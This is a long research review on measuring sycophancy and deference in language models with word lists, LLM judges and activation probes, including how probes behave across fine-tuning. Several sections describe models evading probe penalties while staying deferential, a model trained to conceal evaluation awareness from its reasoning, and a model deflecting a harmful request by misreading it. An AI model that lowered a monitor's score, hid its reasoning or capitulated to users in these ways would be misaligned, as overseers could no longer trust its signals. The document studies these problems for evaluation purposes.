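The hedges include "seems", "might", "could", "perhaps", "probably" and "unclear". The boosters include "clearly", "obviously", "definitely" and "certainly". A 50-word explanation with one booster and three hedges scores −4.

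The researchers ignore a listed word if a negation such as "not", "no" or "never" appears among the three words before it, because a simple count would treat "not clearly" as a sign of confidence. However, the rule doesn't count "not clearly" as a hedge, although it is one. It can also remove real boosters. In "The narrator is not at fault, clearly", the word "not" comes three words before "clearly", so this confident sentence scores zero.

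Other errors come from words with several uses. "You could have called her first" counts as a hedge, although it is a criticism. The list also misses phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure, but", which expresses doubt without using any listed word. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge both kinds of error.

They also checked candidate hedges before including them. In 200 randomly chosen uses of "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid", none expressed doubt, and about two thirds asserted a judgement, as in "Your reaction is reasonable." Each word appeared at least 0.16 times per 100 words in a collection of about 15 million words, so including any one of them would have added at least 24,000 false hedges.

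A word list for deference would need similar checks, because "good point" can introduce a concession or soften a refusal. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva warn that their choices may not suit other subjects.

Hedges are also an uncertain sign of politeness. In *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025), language models rated the politeness of short messages and explained their ratings. Another model, GPT-5-mini, then scored how well the explanations matched criteria that psychologists had approved. The psychologists generally agreed with its scores for obvious cues such as "please" and "thank you", but found that it often gave too much credit to "I think", "maybe" and "could you", which didn't always make a message polite.

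The psychologists were correcting a language model rather than a word list, so being able to read the whole sentence doesn't prevent this mistake. The experts reviewed only 10 to 20 examples per task, enough to identify the problem but too few to estimate how common it is.

### How judges score sycophancy

If the instructions for an LLM judge define a behaviour vaguely, its scores depend on how it interprets the definition. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to judge whether replies contained excessive praise. Its scores had an AUROC of 0.700 against human labels.

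Judging praise is difficult because the right amount depends on the user. "Great work!" is a normal thing to say to a five-year-old who has solved a simple sum, but sounds like flattery if the user is an engineer. The researchers therefore gave the language model a narrower task, which was to find each sentence of praise and rate its strength. A formula then calculates

excess praise = max(0, P − W)

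where P is the amount of praise in the reply and W is the amount the situation warrants. W increases with the quality of the user's contribution and decreases with the ability expected of that user. If P is 0.6, and W is 0.5 for the child and 0.1 for the engineer, the same reply has an excess of 0.1 in one case and 0.5 in the other.

This method reached an AUROC of 0.919. Part of its advantage probably comes from the researchers fitting the formula to human labels, which the generic judge did not have.

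An LLM judge needs the earlier conversation to assess deference. Given only the final reply, it can't determine whether the model changed its answer or whether the user's evidence justified a change.

People don't fully agree on these labels either. Two of the researchers agreed well on which praise was excessive, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.742. Two experienced schoolteachers, who received only a definition of praise, agreed less with each other (0.581) and less still with the researchers (0.454 on average). A judge that matches its developers' labels may therefore match other people's less closely.

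LLM judges tend to be more reliable on simpler questions. Alnasser and colleagues' judge was much better at detecting apologies than at deciding what had happened to the disputed claim. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found a similar difference when GPT-4.1-mini sorted free-form advice into five verdicts. On 59 replies, two people agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.59, but the model's agreement with them was 0.36 and 0.47. When the question was whether the reply blamed the narrator, the model's agreement with people rose to between 0.79 and 0.90.

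Many of the model's errors involved cautious replies. It labelled 40% of the replies as giving no verdict, compared with 15% to 19% for the human labellers. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that it was treating hedged advice as a refusal to judge. An LLM judge scoring deference could similarly miss that a model is holding its position if the model uses tentative language.

The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes a much larger text-based study, which Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026. They tested 11 models on 11,587 prompts, which were requests for advice, Reddit posts and descriptions of harmful actions. On average, the models validated users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also validated the poster 51% of the time in 2,000 of the prompts where the Reddit community had judged the poster to be in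 the wrong.

These figures measure something broader than deference. A model may side with a poster because the poster's account swayed it, or because it would have disagreed with Reddit anyway. A reader can't tell which from a single reply, whereas Huang and Cai's formula compares the model's answers when the user takes opposite sides. The study also classed replies only as validating or not, and people often took neutral replies as validation.

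In the researchers' experiments on people, a single sycophantic reply reduced participants' willingness to apologise or resolve a conflict by 10% to 28%. Making the replies warmer or more machine-like had no significant effect on this. A measure that responds mainly to warm wording could therefore miss the harmful part of the reply, which is a reason to measure a reply's position separately from its tone.

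### Order and length

Researchers can also show an LLM judge two replies and ask which one defers more, but the answer may depend on which reply comes first. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) asked four small judges which reply was better in each of 534 pairs, showing every pair in both orders (*Will the Judge Flip?*). Swapping the order changed 31.5% of the most consistent judge's verdicts and 50.4% of the least consistent judge's, about the rate expected if a judge chose at random.

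Repeating 100 pairs in the same order never changed a verdict, so random variation doesn't explain the changes. The verdicts that changed with the order were also less accurate. In the original order, they matched the reference answer 47% to 51% of the time, compared with 60% to 69% for the others.

Running every pair in both orders reveals which verdicts change, but it doubles the number of judgments. Shaik and colleagues instead trained a linear probe on the judge's activations just before its first verdict. The probe's AUROC for predicting which verdicts would change was 0.62 to 0.85. This was 0.06 to 0.11 higher than that of a classifier that used the judge's choice, its stated confidence, its output probabilities and the lengths of the replies. The probe helps researchers decide when to distrust a judge without replacing it.

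Judges can also favour longer or more polished replies. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, tested 50 judges on the adversarial part of LLMBar, a benchmark in which the reply that looks better on the surface is actually worse. They compared the judges' verdicts with probes trained on human labels:

| Method | Agreement with human labels |
| --- | --- |
| Judges' verdicts, averaged over both orders | 45.6% |
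| Classifier that uses only length | about 80% |
| Probe on the judges' activations | 84.6% |
| Probe after removing surface features | 68.6% |
| The same probe with shuffled labels | 50.7% |

The classifier that used only length did almost as well as the ordinary probe, because shorter replies are usually better in this benchmark. The 39-point gap between the verdicts and the probe is therefore weak evidence that the judges' activations contain far more information about which reply is better than their verdicts show. To remove the length shortcut, the researchers estimated how nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, affected the activations. They subtracted those effects and fitted the probe to what remained.

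The 68.6% result shows that the activations contain information about quality beyond a simple effect of those nine features. Other features could still explain some of it. In a separate check on pairs balanced for length, the probe agreed with people 68.4% of the time and the judges' verdicts 48.2%, so the judges' activations contained information about quality that their verdicts did not reflect.

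Some of the probe's remaining lead comes from having human labels to learn from. Mukherjee and Sitaram used the same labels for fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. This raised average agreement from 55.0% to 72.4%, compared with 63.4% for a small probe. In another test, fully fine-tuning one judge worked less well than a probe (65.9% compared with 75.3%), although the researchers hadn't optimised the fine-tuning.

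A small probe's improvement over the raw verdict also varied widely, from 1 to 28 points across eight benchmarks, and was largest where length was a strong clue to the right answer. When judges scored one reply at a time against written criteria, reading the activations gave no advantage. The deference judges discussed so far also score one conversation at a time, so the large gain on LLMBar is weak evidence that probes would outperform them.

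### A judge and a probe on deference

The most direct comparison of an LLM judge and a probe on deference is a student's final report for a 2026 Stanford computer science course. There seems to be no stronger published comparison that scores the same replies with both methods and checks them against human labels. Baez and colleagues compared a probe with word counts, but GPT-5 supplied their labels, so their experiment can't show whether the probe was better than GPT-5.

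The student used Qwen2.5-7B and 200 two-option test questions. In every question, the user was "pretty sure" of the wrong option. GPT-4.1-mini scored the replies for deference from 0 to 100, with instructions to ignore whether the final answer was correct. A generic sycophancy prompt had given scores near zero on this task because it was designed to detect flattery, and the replies were short factual explanations.

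The student built the probe by taking the difference in mean activations at layer 20 between replies to sycophantic and honest system prompts. Steering along this direction raised the sycophancy score a judge gave the model's replies from 4 to 90 on separate questions.

The student then trained copies of the model with different rewards and compared each copy with the original on the test questions:

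| Training reward | Change in correct answers (points) | Change in judge score | Change in probe score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers only | +3.5 | −2.97 | −0.06 |
| Penalty for high judge scores, run 1 | +5.0 | −4.43 | +0.29 |
| Penalty for high judge scores, run 2 | +8.0 | −7.48 | +0.22 |
| Penalty for high judge and probe scores | +0.5 | −1.69 | −2.76 |

When the reward included a penalty for high judge scores, the judge score fell and the probe score rose in both runs. All these changes were statistically significant, but the rise in the probe score was only about a tenth of the standard deviation across replies. The figures are averages, so they don't show how often the two methods disagreed about an individual reply.

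The models' answers provide a third measure. The user always supported the wrong option, so a correct answer means the model didn't adopt the user's view. Correct answers increased by 10 out of 200 in one run and 16 in the other, so the model's behaviour changed in the same direction as the judge score. The probe is therefore the more likely source of the error, although some of the improvement could be because the model got better at the questions.

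The probe's training examples may explain the error. Some of the sycophantic system prompts asked for praise, validation or flattery, and the example questions were about contested opinions on topics such as diet and social media. The direction could therefore respond to a style of writing that became slightly more common in the model's factual explanations, even as the model followed the user less. When the student had the original model read the trained model's replies, the probe score rose by almost the same amount, so the change was in the text itself.

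Finally, the student combined the two methods by penalising both scores during training. The probe score fell by more than one standard deviation, but the judge score didn't change significantly and correct answers barely increased. The model had learned to lower the probe score without becoming noticeably less deferential.

The weighting of the two penalties encouraged this result, because lowering the probe score by one standard deviation earned as much reward as lowering the judge score from 100 to 0. The student tried only one weighting, so a different one might have worked better.

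### Search results and awareness of testing

Studies of other concepts have had larger samples. Bernardelle, Mohtadi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal*, asked six models to grade how well passages answered search queries, on a scale from 0 to 3. They also trained probes on each model's activations to predict human grades, and tested them on new queries. There were 11,386 pairs of queries and passages. The agreement figures are weighted kappas, which penalise large disagreements more than small ones:

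| Model | Share of passages it gave the top grade | Agreement of its grades with people | Agreement of the probe with people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.1% | 0.430 | 0.395 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.1% | 0.439 | 0.427 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.7% | 0.419 | 0.443 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.9% | 0.255 | 0.322 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.0% | 0.239 | 0.393 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 26.5% | 0.242 | 0.321 |

People gave the top grade to 5.7% of the passages. Aya gave it to 37% and had the largest gap between its grades and its probe. Bernardelle and colleagues suggest that models' internal estimates of relevance may be better than the grades they give.

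Much of the gap could also come from a badly calibrated scale, as with stated confidence. If using the human labels to lower all of Aya's grades closed the gap, the disagreement would mostly be about the cutoffs between grades rather than which passages are more relevant.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared probes with an LLM judge that measured something related but different. The probes distinguished test prompts from ordinary user messages, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer in each of six models. The judge, GPT-5.4, scored the models' replies from 0 to 3 for how clearly they showed awareness of being tested. At least 93.9% of each model's replies scored zero.

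The rank correlation between the probe and judge scores was below 0.19 in every model and at every layer, which was mostly no better than random directions. This seems like a serious disagreement, but the correlation couldn't have been very high. If a fraction q of replies receive the same nonzero score and the rest receive zero, the highest possible rank correlation is

√(3q(1 − q))

In the model that mentioned being tested most often, q was about 0.061, which gives a maximum of about 0.41. In the model that mentioned it least, q was 0.0017 and the maximum was about 0.07. These limits assume that each reply counts separately and ignore the few scores above 1. The researchers also calculated the correlations using only prompts from an honesty test, so the probe had no ordinary messages to distinguish from the test prompts.

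A model can represent a prompt as a test without mentioning it, so the low correlation doesn't mean either measure is wrong. The two are still connected, since pushing activations toward the evaluation side of the probe direction raised the average judge score by roughly 0.2 to 1.5 points in the steered models. For deference, a probe might similarly detect that the user is putting pressure on the model, while a judge checks the reply to see whether the model gave in.

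### Asking the model for a number

Researchers could also ask the assistant to rate its own deference from 0 to 9. This doesn't require activations, but Martorell and Bianchi found several problems with this kind of rating for states such as happiness and focus. They compared ratings with probe scores in eight models across 100 conversations of ten turns each. They asked the rating questions separately, so earlier questions couldn't affect later ones.

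Over the conversations, the models' ratings of happiness, interest and focus rose on average, while the corresponding probe scores fell. Where the relationship was significant and positive, the probe score from before the question explained an average of 2.0% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 13.6% for the score after the question. Because asking a question shifts the probe score substantially, the rating may reflect the model's state while answering more than its state during the conversation.

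The ratings didn't isolate the state in the question either. A rating was more strongly related to its own probe than to any of the other three in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and concept. A happiness rating, for example, could be more closely related to the probe for interest. Steering along a concept's direction usually moved its rating as expected, though, so the ratings do draw on information in the activations.

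Asking a model to report its own deference may also put pressure on it. "Did you just give in to me?" is a leading question, and a deferential model might say yes whether or not it had changed its position.

### Cost and access

The main practical advantage of probes is that they need little extra compute when the model is already running. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* reports probes that used about a millionth of the compute of LLM monitors. The probes were meant to detect conversations that could lead to serious harm, using activations that Llama 3.3 70B had already computed to answer the user. They added only a small calculation, while an LLM monitor had to process the conversation from the beginning.

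The probes were about as accurate as medium-sized LLM monitors, and the largest prompted models were the most accurate. When both methods wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, the best probe detected 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best LLM monitor detected 55%.

Both monitors would raise mostly false alarms if the behaviour were rare. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 conversations are high-stakes. The probe would find 43 of them but also flag 999 ordinary ones, so only about 4% of its warnings would be correct. The LLM monitor would find 55, and about 5% of its warnings would be correct.

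The researchers therefore used a probe to select conversations for an LLM to check. The probe scored every conversation, and the LLM scored those closest to the middle of the probe's ranking. They then averaged the two scores for those conversations. This worked better than either method alone at a range of fixed budgets.

But half the conversations in their test sets were high-stakes, so the middle of the ranking was a sensible place to look for uncertain cases. If only one conversation in a thousand involved deference, the middle would contain ordinary conversations that nobody needs to check, and a deployed system would have to select cases near a threshold much higher in the ranking.

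Probes also lose most of their compute advantage when they score another assistant's transcript. The reader model has to process the whole transcript just for the probe, which takes about as much compute as running a judge of the same size that outputs a single number. Once the reader model has computed the activations, though, additional probes for politeness or uncertainty take almost no extra compute.

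### What a disagreement can mean

Suppose a judge gives the Berlin Wall reply a low deference score because the reply still gives the date as 1989, while a probe gives it a high score. The judge may have missed a concession elsewhere in the reply, or the probe may be responding to the apology. Both scores could also be accurate, if the judge was instructed to score the final answer and the probe was trained on labels that describe tone. In that case, more accurate scoring wouldn't remove the disagreement, and the researcher would have to decide whether to measure the answer or the tone.

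Before looking for errors, it helps to check whether the two methods rank the replies differently. If the rankings are similar but one method gives higher scores throughout, as may be partly true of Aya's relevance grades, a new threshold could resolve most of the disagreement. If the rankings differ, people can label a sample of replies without seeing either score. The sample should include some replies the methods agree on, because both may make the same mistake, such as treating every apology as a concession.

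Human labels can establish what the text says, but only rerunning the conversation can show whether the user's opinion changed the answer. A probe that predicts changes the judge misses is measuring something useful about behaviour. In the Stanford project, the change in the model's answers was evidence for the judge.

A probe on the answering model may also give a high score when the reply shows no sign of deference. The transcript can't show whether the probe has detected a hidden tendency or made a mistake. The evidence for a hidden tendency would be stronger if high scores predicted that the model would give in when the user pressed harder.

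### Training a probe on a judge's labels

Comparisons are less informative when an LLM judge also supplied the probe's labels. Baez and colleagues used such labels, as did the study of high-stakes conversations, in which GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data. People checked a sample of the labels in both studies, but the reported accuracy still measures how well the probe reproduces the judge's labels.

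Random labelling errors do limited damage. If a judge mislabels one reply in ten with no pattern, a probe can't learn those mistakes, and with enough examples it may become more accurate than its labels. Systematic errors do more damage. Suppose a test set has 500 replies that give in and 500 that hold firm, and 100 of the firm replies are polite. The judge labels those 100 as deferential and every other reply correctly.

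A probe that learns the judge's mistake will match all 1,000 of the judge's labels, including the 100 that are wrong. A probe that classifies every reply correctly will match only the other 900, so a researcher who tests against the judge's labels will choose the worse probe. Adding more labels from the same judge won't help, but a few dozen human labels for polite refusals could reveal the problem.

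Removing ambiguous cases can hide such mistakes. In the high-stakes study, the researchers discarded conversations that GPT-4o labeled as ambiguous or with low confidence. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but the reported accuracy applies only to the clearer cases. Baez and colleagues also left out unclear replies, so their results have the same limit.

No single measure is the best choice for every purpose, because they differ in the access they need as well as in their errors:

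| Measure | Access needed | Cost | What it responds to | Known faults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word list | The reply | Almost nothing | The listed words and phrases | Misses concessions in other words and confuses polite wording with deference |
| LLM judge | The full conversation | One model run per conversation, or two when comparing replies in both orders | The behaviour in its instructions, and sometimes wording, length or order | Agrees with people much less on subtle questions than on simple ones |
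| Observed answers | The ability to run the assistant repeatedly | Several runs per question | Changes in the answer under a particular kind of pressure | Results may not apply to other kinds of pressure |
| Linear probe | Activations from the assistant or from a reader model | Almost nothing if the model is already running, otherwise about one model run | Whatever separated its training examples | Can learn politeness or a judge's mistakes, and may fail on new kinds of conversation |

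## Probe readings before and after further training

Researchers often want to know whether further training has made a model defer more. Probe scores alone can't show this, because a probe's weights are fitted to the activations of one version of the model. If the score rises after fine-tuning, the model may be deferring more often, or the training may have changed how it represents the same conversations.

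Suppose replies that give in score 3 points higher than replies that hold firm. If fine-tuning adds 0.6 to every score without changing how often the model gives in, the average rises as much as it would if the model gave in on another 20% of questions. AUROC wouldn't reveal this shift, since adding the same amount to every score doesn't affect it.

It helps to run both versions on the same replies. Here are some made-up average scores from the old probe:

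| Model that reads the replies | Old version's replies | New version's replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old version | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| New version | 1.3 | 1.5 |

When each version reads its own replies, the probe reading rises from 0.4 to 1.5. When the old version reads both sets, the reading is only 0.2 higher on the new replies, so the change in text accounts for only that much of the 1.1-point rise. The other 0.9 comes from the changed weights, since it appears even when both versions read identical replies. It could be a meaningless offset, or a stronger tendency to give in that doesn't yet show in the replies. To find out which, a researcher would have to put both versions under pressure and record their answers.

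### Three ways to compare versions

Researchers have three main ways to deal with this problem:

| Method | What it can show | What it can't show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refit the probe on each version | Whether the activations still contain the information in linear form | Whether one version defers more than another |
| Keep the old direction | How far activations have moved along a fixed line | Whether the movement reflects behaviour |
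| Have one separate frozen model read all the replies | Whether the text has changed in a way the probe responds to | Any change that doesn't reach the text, or whether the text changed in substance or only in style |

Refitting the probe for each version of the model suits it to that version's activations, but the scores are no longer on the same scale. If a researcher balances the two classes and rescales the activations before each fit, the average training score will be about the same for a model that gives in on 10% of questions as for one that gives in on 60%.

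Reusing the probe direction fitted before further training keeps the readings on the same scale, but the probe may stop working. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* tested this by fitting probes for harmful requests on four base models and applying them unchanged to two successors of each, one trained on a stronger model's written reasoning and one trained to follow instructions. The difference between the mean activations for unsafe and safe prompts rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

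If further training only rotated the deference direction by an angle θ, the old probe would keep a fraction cos θ of the new model's class separation. For the successors trained on written reasoning, this predicts 82% to 86%, but the old probes kept 88% to 98%. The size of the rotation also didn't predict the change in accuracy, so a large angle alone isn't enough reason to discard a probe.

This is encouraging for probes that classify prompts, but deference is a harder case. "How can I kill a person?" is harmful whichever model receives it, so the labels stayed the same across versions. Training can change whether a model gives in to an objection, and an old probe would have to track that change. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, so some of what transferred was a response to alarming language.

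*Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) suggests two ways to measure how much a model's representation has changed. Direction stability is the cosine similarity between directions fitted separately on the two versions. Representation drift is

1 − average of cos(h_old(x), h_new(x))

where h_old(x) and h_new(x) are the two versions' activations for the same input x. These could disagree. If training added the same large vector to every activation, drift would be high, but the difference of means wouldn't change at all. In the paper's experiments they agreed closely. Neither measures behaviour, so a researcher still needs the answers.

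Prompts can affect the comparison too. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fits truth probes on an unmodified model, applies them unchanged to fine-tuned versions, and reports the drift separately for a plain prompt and three system prompts. Readers can then check whether an apparent effect of training appears under only one prompt.

The third method, a separate frozen reader, guarantees that identical replies get identical scores. The Stanford student project used the original model as the reader to confirm that the rise in probe score came from the replies themselves. But the score may still rise if a new version becomes chattier without giving in more.

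### When yielding appears in training

Huang and Cai's planted verdicts avoid most of these problems for behaviour, because every version of a model answers the same questions after the same first verdict. Huang and Cai used them on 741 checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training) from 30 lineages, each running from a base model to a released one. Of these checkpoints, 504 were from pretraining.

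In most of these lineages, deference and capitulation were already present before post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant and is often blamed for sycophancy because it rewards answers that people like. In OLMo-3 7B, capitulation to a stated opinion rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps of developers adding instruction-style data to pretraining. K2-Horizon 3.7B already deferred and capitulated at its earliest measured checkpoint. Apertus v1 8B was an exception, with capitulation rising from 0.10 to 0.27 when developers fine-tuned it on example answers.

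Across 29 lineages, capitulation changed by a median of 0.11 between the base and released models, falling in some and rising in others. Post-training therefore usually adjusted an existing tendency. Huang and Cai can't say which part of post-training caused each change, because the data, training objective and length of training often changed together.

Post-training mostly determines which questions a model yields on. Huang and Cai tried to predict this pattern in each released model from earlier checkpoints, after accounting for how the checkpoint answered without pressure. Among six models that shared a base with others, the model's own checkpoint after preference training removed 85% to 98% of the remaining prediction error for stated opinions on moral questions. The best checkpoint from a sibling, a model trained differently from the same base, removed at most 44%, and the base model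 removed at most 15%.

For Tülu-3 70B, Huang and Cai listed the fifth of questions on which pressure had the most effect. A list of the same length from the model's own preference-trained checkpoint contained 90% of those questions, and one from a sibling model contained 50%, compared with 20% for a random list. An auditor who reused the sibling's list would therefore miss half of the questions on which pressure most affected the model.

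### What activations add to the prediction

Huang and Cai also tested whether activations help predict this pattern. For each earlier checkpoint, they subtracted the activations after a neutral line from those after an opposing opinion, then fitted a new linear predictor that used the differences to predict how strongly the released model yields on each question. They compared prediction errors on held-out questions instead of raw scores, so the checkpoints' different scales didn't matter.

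When the conversations used plain speaker labels ("User" and "Assistant"), the largest gain was 0.26, from a sibling in the OLMo-3 32B family. Its activations removed a further 26% of the error left after accounting for answers without pressure, more than the 17% to 21% that its behaviour under pressure had removed. Together, they still removed far less than the behaviour of the released model's own preference-trained checkpoint, which removed over 90% on its own.

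Other gains were smaller. The base models' activations added 0.07 for the 7B OLMo models and 0.17 to 0.18 for the 32B models. Activations from the preference-trained checkpoints added at most 0.02, because those checkpoints' behaviour already closely matched that of the released models.

Some of the gain does not come from a shared training history. Activations from unrelated models added at most roughly 0.03 to 0.11, depending on the released model, perhaps because any capable model represents what the stories are about. The gain also depended on the format of the conversation. For a 7B sibling, it was zero with plain speaker labels and 0.30 with the chat format.

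When Huang and Cai removed a single probe direction, the pattern of questions on which the model yielded hardly changed. Adding a direction changed how much the model yielded overall, but didn't move this pattern closer to that of the released model they were studying. A direction could therefore help control how much a model defers without helping to identify the questions where it is most vulnerable.

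### A partisan direction before and after preference training

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) kept one direction fixed to study political leanings. For this part of the study, Tam ran 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress through a frozen copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the assistant version of the model, and fitted probes to tell Republican tweets from Democratic ones. At layer 18, the AUROC was 0.935.

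Tam then applied the direction to the activations of the base and assistant versions on 84 prompts such as "Abortion access in America should be". The base model's scores ranged from −0.5 to 1.253 and the assistant's from −0.011 to 0.388, less than a quarter as wide. Positive scores mean Republican. The base model often continued a prompt in a partisan voice, while the assistant listed arguments on both sides. Tam concludes that preference training left the partisan structure in place but disconnected it from what the model writes.

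The narrower range is hard to interpret because Tam took a probe fitted on the assistant and applied it to the base model. Tam warns in a footnote that the base model's scores shouldn't be read as partisan. The base model's activations might vary more in every direction, which could be tested by measuring the spread along random directions. Fitting a probe on the base model would show whether its own partisan direction is similar to the assistant's.

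Even the assistant's scores are misleading if taken literally. Its replies were balanced, but their scores averaged 0.169, about twice the average for Republican tweets (0.080). Tam attributes most of this offset to the average position of congressional tweets along the direction, which the analysis puts at 0.114. That explanation can't be right unless the two calculations used different scales, because Democratic tweets averaged −0.086 and the average for all tweets must lie between the two parties' averages.

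Tam's other explanation is more convincing. The feature that contributed most to the assistant's scores responded to numbered lists, citations and formal language, which happened to be more common in the Republican tweets. Preference training had taught the assistant to write this way. A deference probe could have the same problem if its training examples link a formal style to holding firm. A new version of the assistant might then seem less deferential just because it uses more lists.

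Tam also added individual features to both models' activations. The base model's text became more partisan, while the assistant's stayed balanced. The partisan score necessarily moved by the same amount in both, because adding a fixed vector always changes a fixed weighted sum by the same amount. Only the difference in the text is evidence that training changed how the model responds to these features. However, Tam's earlier work had reversed the assistant's political stance by adding the full direction, so training did not completely remove these features' influence on the assistant's text.

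### Base-model probes on a trained descendant

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised that it was being tested, and to stop mentioning this in its reasoning. They used the sign to label each reply, then used ten evaluation-awareness probes, all built on the original model, to predict when the trained model would produce it.

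The best probe had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four benchmarks. It scored 0.794 on ordinary user conversations but scored close to chance on two benchmarks designed to study evaluation awareness. Probes built from contrasting prompts, such as one with the user described as real and another with the user described as an evaluator, had median AUROCs of 0.45 to 0.56.

One of these contrast probes scored 0.931 on a set of reasoning problems. But each of those prompts began with either "Answer" or "Make", and the first word alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. Someone who tested the probe only on this set would have thought it transferred very well.

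The poor results don't necessarily mean that the representation moved, because the old contrast direction could still influence the behaviour it failed to predict. When Donnelly and colleagues added it to the trained model's activations, the share of replies with the sign rose from 5.0% to 40.8% on a set of harmful requests. Subtracting it lowered the share to 0.2%. Huang and Cai describe similar work by Moskvoretskii and colleagues, in which directions from early pretraining, including one for sycophancy, still steered the finished models.

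The probes and the sign may instead have tracked different things. The trained model used the sign mostly for prompts that looked like exam questions, and much less for harmful requests that seemed intended to test its safety. A probe meant to detect when the model is being watched by an evaluator could work as intended and still miss the exam questions. The researchers built every probe without using the sign's meaning, so the experiment doesn't show how well a probe fitted to the sign would do.

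### Penalising a probe score

So far, the probes have only measured the effects of training. Researchers can also train a model to lower its probe score. An early example for sycophancy came from Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They put the probe in a reward model, a separate model that scores replies according to what people are likely to prefer, and changed the reward to

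new reward = R − λS

where R is the original reward, S is the sycophancy score from the probe, and λ sets the size of the penalty. They fitted the probe with about 400 labelled examples, and it was 94% accurate on held-out ones.

The researchers then asked a chat model for feedback on poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. For each request, the chat model wrote up to 32 replies and the researchers kept the one with the highest reward. GPT-4 judged how much more positive the feedback was when the user liked the poem. As the number of replies increased, this gap grew under the original reward from the reward model UltraRM but shrank when the penalty was added. A second reward model, Starling-RM, reduced the gap even without the penalty, and adding the penalty reduced it further.

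The judge's ratings are better evidence than a lower probe score would have been, because the penalty didn't act on them directly. But Papadatos and Freedman never changed the chat model's weights. They only chose among replies it could already write, so their result doesn't show what would happen if a model could adapt to the penalty over thousands of training steps.

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) added a probe penalty while training models on toxic text. The penalty slightly limited the rise in toxicity, but it did no better than simpler methods, and the models partly evaded the probe. Probe scores worked better when used to choose which of two replies a model should prefer.

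*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compared penalties from a frozen probe with penalties from a probe updated as the model changed. Training against a frozen probe moved the models' activations to the safe side of the boundary, but the models kept complying with harmful requests. Training against updated probes substantially reduced harmful replies and also made a reasoning model more honest. In one example, a user claimed to know that the T. rex never existed and asked for an article proving it. The original Qwen3-14B wrote the article, while the trained version challenged the claim.

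Training with updated probes can still produce odd behaviour. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, one trained model gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. The reply was harmless, but the model had learned to misread the request instead of refusing it. A deference penalty might similarly teach a model to misread objections, which would lower its deference score without making it better at weighing them.

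Probes refitted after training detected harmfulness and dishonesty about as well as those fitted before, which is encouraging for monitoring. The behaviour had changed a lot but the AUROC had not, so a refitted probe's AUROC doesn't measure how often a behaviour occurs.

### Why optimisation can break a measure

Before training, a probe's score may predict deference because the two usually go together. Training then favours any change that lowers the score, including changes that leave deference unchanged. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one once it becomes a target.

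In the earlier example, the probe scores a polite concession 3 and a blunt one 2, so a model can lower its score by a third by dropping the courtesies while still giving in every time. If the model's tone is easier to change than its answers, training will probably change the tone first, and the score will fall even though the model is as deferential as before.

A penalty on the model's own activations gives the model a second way to lower the probe's score without becoming less deferential. Moving every activation a distance c against a probe direction of length 1 lowers every score by c, and if later layers ignore that direction, the replies don't change. Updating the probe makes this harder, because the new probe can be fit to the difference between the classes wherever it has moved. Scoring the replies with a separate frozen model that reads them prevents it, since the model being trained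 can affect the frozen model only through its text. The model being trained can still lower the score by changing its tone.

Measures based on text have the same weakness. If developers penalised a model whenever its written reasoning mentioned taking a shortcut, the model could stop mentioning shortcuts but keep taking them. Donnelly and colleagues deliberately created a similar gap between reasoning and behaviour by training their model to stop mentioning tests. On MMLU questions, the share of replies whose reasoning treated the question as part of a test fell from 34.5% in the original model to 17.0% in the trained model, yet the trained model put its section sign in 99.7% of its answers. Someone reading only the reasoning would have concluded that the model recognised tests half as often after training.
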